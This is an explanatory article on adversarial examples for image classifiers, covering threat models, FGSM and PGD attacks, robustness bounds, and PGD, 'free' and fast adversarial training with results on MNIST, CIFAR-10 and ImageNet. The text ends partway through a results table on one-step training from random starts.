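# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: robustness gains, accuracy costs and the failure of logit pairing

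## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, a defence, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the alteration in many small steps. The resulting model is harder to fool, but it takes more computation to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Researchers have proposed many defences that are stronger or need less computation, but it is hard to tell which of them work, because a model that withstands an attack may fail when the same attack runs for longer. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence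 from 2018, lost nearly all of its reported robustness when the attack ran for longer.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function that maps pixel values to a score for each class. Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes, and is harder to classify.

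Those ten scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class y, or −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The loss is 0.41 if the true class has the logit of 2 and 2.41 if it has the logit of 0. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding a constant to every logit does not change this loss, but multiplying every logit by a constant does. Multiplying the logits by 10, to give 20, 10 and 0, keeps the predicted class the same but raises its probability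 above 0.9999.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. For CIFAR-10 that gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. Written out, it is

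∇_x loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

A small step along this gradient tends to lower the logit of the true class and raise the logits of the other classes, especially the most probable ones. Both terms shrink towards zero as p_y approaches 1, so an attacker has very little gradient to follow when the model is very confident, even if an adversarial example exists nearby.

### What the attacker may do

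A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies the attacks the model should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The capability is usually a limit on the size of the change. Under the most common limit, the attacker may choose any image in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original, which means that no pixel value may differ from the original by more than ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with an ε of 8/255 each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once, each in its own direction.

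*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These radii come from earlier work, which chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere in the ball. A very large ε would make the test pointless, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

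A real attacker has no reason to keep perturbations inside an ℓ∞ ball, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They still defend using it because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. But robustness inside the ball is not evidence of robustness to a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

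An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so testing a defence only against them is a weaker test of its robustness.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must work from the model's outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. Measured accuracy can differ greatly between the two settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when the examples were built on an independently trained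 copy, and to 86.0% when they were built on a copy trained only on clean images. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, since a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Computing clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image, but computing robust accuracy requires finding the worst allowed change to each image. Croce and colleagues note that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

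So researchers close in on the number from two sides. Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of 100 test images, all of which the model had classified correctly. Those 40 failures are certain. The other 60 images may be safe, or the attack may have missed something, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Every attack gives an upper bound of this sort, and a weak attack gives a flattering one. Now suppose a proof shows, for 35 of the images, that no point in the ball changes the answer. Robust accuracy is then at least 35%, and the 25 images in between remain undecided. (For the loss the bounds swap places: the loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.)

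Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, show how such a proof can work. They wrote the ball and the network as a system of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the units that may switch on or off within the ball. A solver then searched the ball for an input that gives some wrong class a higher score than the true one. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the image has a certificate. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 of the pixel range (about 25/255), they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest, so the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy were equal.

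The upper and lower bounds on robustness seldom meet on larger networks. Exact solvers become too slow, and faster methods overestimate the set of outputs the network can produce, so they fail to certify many images that are safe. Developers can train a network to be easy to certify, but as of June 2026 Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still report that such networks often lose clean accuracy, while adversarially trained networks keep more of it but are hard to verify. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds from attacks. Many of the later ones come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled to run without tuning and that is now the standard test.

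### The first attacks

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, cite an early case study on SpamBayes, an email spam filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every image they tried. The network labelled several of their altered ImageNet photographs as "ostrich", although the photographs showed quite different things.

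Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole pixel range left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the vulnerability could not be peculiar to a single model.

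Szegedy and colleagues supposed that the networks were too irregular, with rare pockets of error between the training points. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite. They thought the networks behave too much like linear functions, and that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output.

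A small calculation shows why. Take a linear model that multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. A single input then adds about 0.0003 to the score, which is negligible. But every contribution has the same sign, and the total is

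3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

No pixel has changed visibly, yet an image that scored −0.9 now has a positive score. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02. In general, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. With the same weights, the shift for a 784-pixel MNIST image would be 0.25.

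The argument is correct for a linear model, but it is less clear whether it explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise, that a network is linear in the region around an input, and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict form of the explanation, but a looser form could still hold, because a function with many bends can still be nearly linear.

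The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from the argument has lasted better than the argument itself. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear and takes one step of the full allowed size:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x loss)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient computation per image. It made an ImageNet network classify a panda as a gibbon by changing each pixel value by about 1/255. On MNIST, with a perturbation size ε of a quarter of the pixel range (about 64/255), a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

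### Training against a single step

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, but their search was too slow for wide use. FGSM was fast enough to run at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them, which they regenerated against the current network at each step. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left that error at 86% to 90%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation. The result is limited because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

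Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet and tested it against something else. They trained Inception v3, a large image network of the time, on batches in which half of the images were adversarial. Their one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the model considers least likely. They then attacked the network with that step, and also with about ten small steps of 1/255 each. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

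| Attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Several steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defence looks almost perfect against one-step attacks and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. It gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks, and in the last row the defended network does slightly worse than the undefended one. The limit on the size of the change was the same throughout, but the multi-step attacker searched more carefully within it. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, which did not help, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

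When they used plain FGSM for both training and testing, the network scored higher on FGSM images at ε = 8/255 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They named this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the true label, and a single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack either did not use the true label or took several steps, so they advised against measuring robustness with FGSM.

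The attack's use of the true label may not be the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that had no access to true labels, and attributes it to one-step training itself. After enough of this training, a step along the gradient sign can lower the loss instead of raising it. Under either explanation, the network has adapted to the one image that FGSM produces in each ball and remains vulnerable elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so one step tends to land near the point that many steps would reach, and FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

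## How projected gradient descent searches for an adversarial example

PGD has the advantage over FGSM where the loss curves inside the ball, because it computes a fresh gradient before each of its small steps and can change direction. Its update is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t), y) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is the true label, L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the ball. The attack raises the loss, so "ascent" would describe it better than "descent". The name comes from optimisation, where the usual task is minimisation, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

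### The parts of the update

The search begins at a random point, which Mądry and colleagues draw uniformly from the ball. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value therefore starts with its own random shift of up to 8/255 in either direction. Each new random start explores a different part of the ball, whereas an attack that starts from the original image takes the same path every time.

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and keeps only the signs. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 for one pixel value and 0.01 for another. A step along the raw gradient would move the first value fifty times as far as the second. But the ball limits each value separately, so moving one does not reduce how far the other can move. If the loss is roughly linear over a single step, it rises most when both values move the full distance α. Using signs also makes the step size easier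 to choose, because every step has the same length regardless of the gradient's size.

After the step, the projection moves any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255, if a value was originally 120 and a step takes it to 129, the projection sets it to 128. The attack also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so a value that was originally 3 can range only from 0 to 11.

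The attacker chooses the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 to train on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 40 steps of 0.01 to train on MNIST at ε = 0.3. When the attack uses restarts, an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so 20 runs of 40 steps can require 800 of each per image.

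### Two examples with one pixel

As an example, consider an attack on a single pixel value that runs for 7 steps with ε = 8 and α = 2, both in units of 1/255. The shift from the original value is δ, in the same units. If the loss rises with δ everywhere, the gradient is always positive, so each step adds 2 to δ. From a random start at −5, the first six steps move δ to −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The seventh would move it to 9, but the projection returns it to 8, the edge of the ball, where the loss is highest.

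Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, but the ball is 16 wide, so a search that starts at −8 ends at +6, short of the maximum at +8. Any start below −6 falls short in the same way, which happens in one random start in eight. With 20 steps, the attack can reach the edge from any start.

FGSM gets from 0 to the edge of this ball in one step, so PGD can be the weaker attack if its steps are too few or too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports such a case for classifiers of numerical, tabular cybersecurity data. With steps of 0.01, PGD did less damage than FGSM. It grew stronger as the step size increased, and did more damage than FGSM with steps of 0.05 or more.

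Now suppose the loss curves as L(δ) = 1 − (δ − 3)²/25, with a peak of 1 at δ = 3. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.64 and the gradient is positive. FGSM therefore jumps to δ = 8, far past the peak, where the loss is 0 and the network does better on this image than it did before the attack.

PGD with α = 2 moves from 0 to 2, where the loss is 0.96 and still rising. The next step takes it to 4, where the loss is again 0.96 but the gradient is negative, so the attack steps back to 2. It then alternates between 2 and 4 indefinitely. Steps of this size will never reach the nearby peak at 3, but a single step of size 1 from either point would. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the wider point that steps built from gradient signs can fail to converge even on convex functions, which are the easy case in optimisation. This example is such a case, since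 the negative of its loss is convex.

The same thing happens on real networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show a run against a robust CIFAR-10 network in which PGD began to alternate between two images after 845 steps. Once PGD returns to an image it has already visited, it can only repeat the same path, so they stopped the attack there. On 12 defended networks, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as a full 1,000 steps, with up to 96% less computation. They saw cycles only on the boundary of the ball, but an image is on the boundary as soon as one of its thousands of values reaches its limit, so other values may still oscillate within their limits, as in the example.

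### Which loss to raise

The attack usually maximises cross-entropy, but a higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the image is closer to misclassification. Suppose that at one point in the ball, a three-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and each of the others 0.275. It classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. At another point, it gives the true class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.52, so it misclassifies the image, but the cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attack that maximised cross-entropy over these two points would select the first, where the network is still correct.

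The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class:

max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong. At the two points above it is −0.49 and +0.08, so it ranks them correctly.

The margin loss also helps against very confident networks. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so tiny gradients are not a problem unless they become zero. But if the network gives the true class a probability close enough to 1, rounding can turn the cross-entropy gradient into exact zeros, and then PGD does not move. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 78.94% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy but only 40.28% with the margin loss. They also proposed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.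 Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change this loss. For example, if the first class is the true one, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do logits of 20, 10 and 0.

No loss is best on every network. Across the 43 networks in that comparison, the version of PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the ratio. But cross-entropy was the strongest choice on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, where it left 44.8% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the margin loss and 46.3% for the ratio.

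### Steps, step size and restarts

A longer search finds more adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained against PGD, with ε at 0.3 of the pixel range:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

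Stopping after one run of 40 steps would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least 3.9 points. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

When PGD succeeds, it usually does so within a few steps. On 11 of the 12 networks that Doldo and colleagues attacked, the median successful attack took three steps, though some images can take thousands. The benefit of restarts depends on the network. In the same researchers' tests on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, with a budget of 500 steps per image, jumping to a new random start whenever a cycle appeared lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that PGD-10 ranked 20 networks almost identically with one restart or five. But the MNIST results above show a much larger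 gain, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) argues that restarts help most against models trained for robustness, because they widen the search.

The number of steps alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at several fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and the smallest steps did not give better final results. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) saw the same levelling-off within 20 steps of size ε/4 on small networks trained to recognise clothing. The average loss curves looked alike on adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. A flat curve therefore shows that a run has stopped making progress, but it gives very little information about how robust the network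 is.

Large steps cover the ball quickly but overshoot peaks, while small steps are more precise but slower. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD in AutoAttack, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best point so far. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) instead shrinks the step from 2ε towards zero on a fixed schedule, twice in each run. Changing the step size during a run can bring only a small benefit. On the released CIFAR-10 network, fixed steps of ε/10 and ε/4 both left about 44.9% accuracy, fixed steps of 2ε left 46.5%, and Auto-PGD left 44.6%.

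### Where 100,000 random starts lead

PGD moves in the direction that increases the loss, so at best it ends at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that projected gradient ascent very probably finds a local maximum in a manageable number of steps, but their proof covers only a two-layer network with a quadratic loss. Even when PGD reaches a local maximum, the ball may contain many others, and the attack may find one far below the highest.

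Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts in the ball around each image until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both an ordinarily trained network and a PGD-trained one.

The runs ended at clearly different images, about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles between them close to 90°. In a CIFAR-10 ball, two random points are typically about 45ε apart in straight-line distance, and opposite corners are about 111ε apart. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Yet for each image and network, the 100,000 final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. This band was much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

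### The first-order conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack relying on the gradient of the loss will find significantly higher maxima. If this is right, a network that withstands PGD will also withstand every other first-order attack, including those not yet invented. They compared this to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They also expected attackers without access to gradients to do worse than PGD.

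The experiment is strong evidence about how PGD behaves on those networks. If even one start in 30,000 had led to a much higher maximum, 100,000 starts would have found it with a probability of about 96%. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that rarer, isolated maxima could still exist. But every run used PGD, and only a few networks were tested, so it is an assumption that no other gradient method would find a higher loss or that the result holds for all networks.

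Later tests on the released networks mostly support the conjecture for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD always reached a higher cross-entropy than PGD with fixed steps, so PGD's losses had clustered somewhat below what gradients can achieve. But the effect on accuracy was small. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.8%, and the full AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%.

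On MNIST, the strongest single attack was Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, without using gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD with five restarts on cross-entropy reduced it to 89.40%. This contradicts the expectation that attackers without gradients would do worse, but it does not refute the conjecture, which covers only first-order attacks.

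*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) challenges the conjecture more directly. It tests Frank-Wolfe, another first-order method, which at each step moves part of the way towards the corner of the ball that the gradient indicates. Frank-Wolfe therefore never leaves the ball and needs no projection. It reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all three model types and both datasets. Whether that counts against the conjecture depends on how large a difference is "significant" and on how well the PGD attack was tuned.

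*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD with random restarts as still the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness. The clustering that supports its use was observed in particular networks, and some later defences produced networks on which PGD at its usual settings finds few of the existing adversarial examples.

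## Training on the worst case found, and what it costs in computation

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max objective:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed changes (the ℓ∞ ball), and E for the average over images x and their labels y. The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the resulting average loss. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

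Goodfellow and colleagues used an average loss with a separate term for clean images. The min-max objective has no such term, but it still covers clean images because the allowed changes include a change of zero. The worst-case loss can therefore never be lower than the clean loss.

If the worst-case loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the true class more than half of the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can alter its answer. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low loss on PGD images doesn't rule out an allowed change that would alter the answer.

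### The training loop

In pseudocode, with k attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, PGD adversarial training looks like this:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat k times:
            δ = δ + α · sign(gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ)
            δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        θ = θ − η · (gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ)
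```

Every image in the batch has its own δ, because the objective averages the worst-case loss of each image. The attack also has to be run again at every update, since a perturbed image that fooled the network before its weights changed may no longer do so. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack from several random starts at each update, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

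### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one

The last line of the loop treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. When the weights change, the worst-case loss changes because the network responds differently to the same image and because a different image may become the worst one. The loop ignores the second effect. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is safe.

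A made-up loss with one weight θ and one pixel shifted by δ is L = θδ − δ²/2, where δ can range from −1 to 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst shift is δ = 0.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.125. If θ rises to 0.6, the worst shift becomes 0.6 and the worst-case loss rises to 0.180, almost the same as the 0.175 it would be with δ held at 0.5. The loss is flat in δ at its peak, so a small movement of the peak has little effect, and the difference becomes negligible as the change in θ shrinks. At θ = 0.5, the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is therefore 0.5, the same as the derivative of L with δ held at 0.5.

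The theorem requires the allowed set to be closed and bounded, as the ball is, and the gradient with respect to the weights to vary continuously. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇_θ [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Training on the worst image as if it were an ordinary training image is then exactly gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and many contain max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Both put kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, so this is probably the least serious of the failures.

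Ties between worst images are a bigger problem. Suppose the loss is L = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative. But then δ = −1 gives a positive loss, so the worst-case loss has gone up. Mądry and colleagues state in a corollary in their appendix that such an update lowers the worst-case loss whenever the gradient is not zero. They prove only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't mean that it falls in the opposite direction. In this example it rises in both directions. For an image classifier, an update that lowers the loss on one worst image may raise it on another that is equally bad. The 100,000 random starts described above led to many maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so near-ties may well be common.

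PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem is about the highest point in the whole ball. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to an attacker confined to the part of the ball where the local maximum is the highest point. The update makes progress against that attacker, but it may not help against attacks elsewhere in the ball.

So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The better evidence is that the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that the resulting networks have held up against later attacks.

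### Robust networks need to be larger

Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network, with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and then kept doubling its size. Ordinary training made even small networks accurate. But small networks trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 ended up predicting the same class for every image.

Ignoring the image is a sensible solution for a network that can do no better. If the network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, its loss is always log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network that classifies clean digits confidently but misclassifies some point in most of the balls around them can have a much higher worst-case loss. To do better than guessing, the network has to separate whole balls instead of single points, which usually requires a more curved boundary.

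On CIFAR-10 they compared an ordinary residual network with a version ten times as wide. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
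| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1. With ordinary training, the same width added 2.5 points of clean accuracy. At this size, the extra capacity mainly reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

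PGD training worked much better on MNIST, where the network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 even under the strongest PGD attack above. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter works as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain value, so an attacker can't affect the output by changing a pixel that is more than ε below the threshold. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and may partly explain why colour photographs are so much harder. But thresholds alone don't make a network robust. When the researchers built similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

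The CIFAR-10 claim held up well. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% its developers reported. PGD training was also among the few defences that withstood a 2018 study of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory", and newer networks have done much better. The top entry on RobustBench reaches 73.71% with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

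### Counting the passes

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. An update with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary update, which is 8 times for the 7-step CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 times for the 40-step MNIST recipe.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares training times for a wide CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary training took 780 minutes, while training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long. On ImageNet, adversarial training required more computation than most groups could manage. Shafahi and colleagues cite one team that used 128 GPUs and note that the developers of adversarial logit pairing used 53.

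There are two obvious ways to save computation. One can get more out of each pass, or take fewer attack steps.

### "Free" training

A backward pass works from the loss through the layers towards the input. It produces the gradient for the weights and, with very little extra work, the gradient for the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient during the update, so each pass discards one of the two.

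Shafahi and colleagues use both. Their method, "free" adversarial training, trains on the same batch m times in a row:

```
δ = 0
for each epoch (the usual number divided by m):
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        repeat m times:
            compute both gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y) in one backward pass
            θ = θ − η · (gradient with respect to θ)
            δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(gradient with respect to δ), −ε, ε)
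```

Repeating each batch gives each image several attack steps, and training for fewer epochs keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next. The network's weights change after every attack step, whereas PGD takes all its steps against fixed weights.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues obtained these results:

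| Training | Clean | PGD-20, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD training and produced slightly higher robustness when tested with PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the free-trained network on RobustBench has 41.47% accuracy, 2.6 points less than the PGD-trained network. Free training does give real robustness for almost no extra computation, but somewhat less than PGD training gives.

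Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of whether adversarial examples built on robust models transfer better to other models, uses it for all its adversarially trained networks.

### One step from a random start

Free training attacks with full-size FGSM steps, yet the resulting networks resist PGD, while networks trained on ordinary FGSM examples do not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference, because FGSM starts from the original image while free training starts from a leftover perturbation.

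They went back to one-step training and changed only how the attack starts and how far it moves. The method draws a random δ from the ball, takes one gradient-sign step, clips the result to the ball and updates the weights. They trained a fairly small network, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD |
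|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's δ | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

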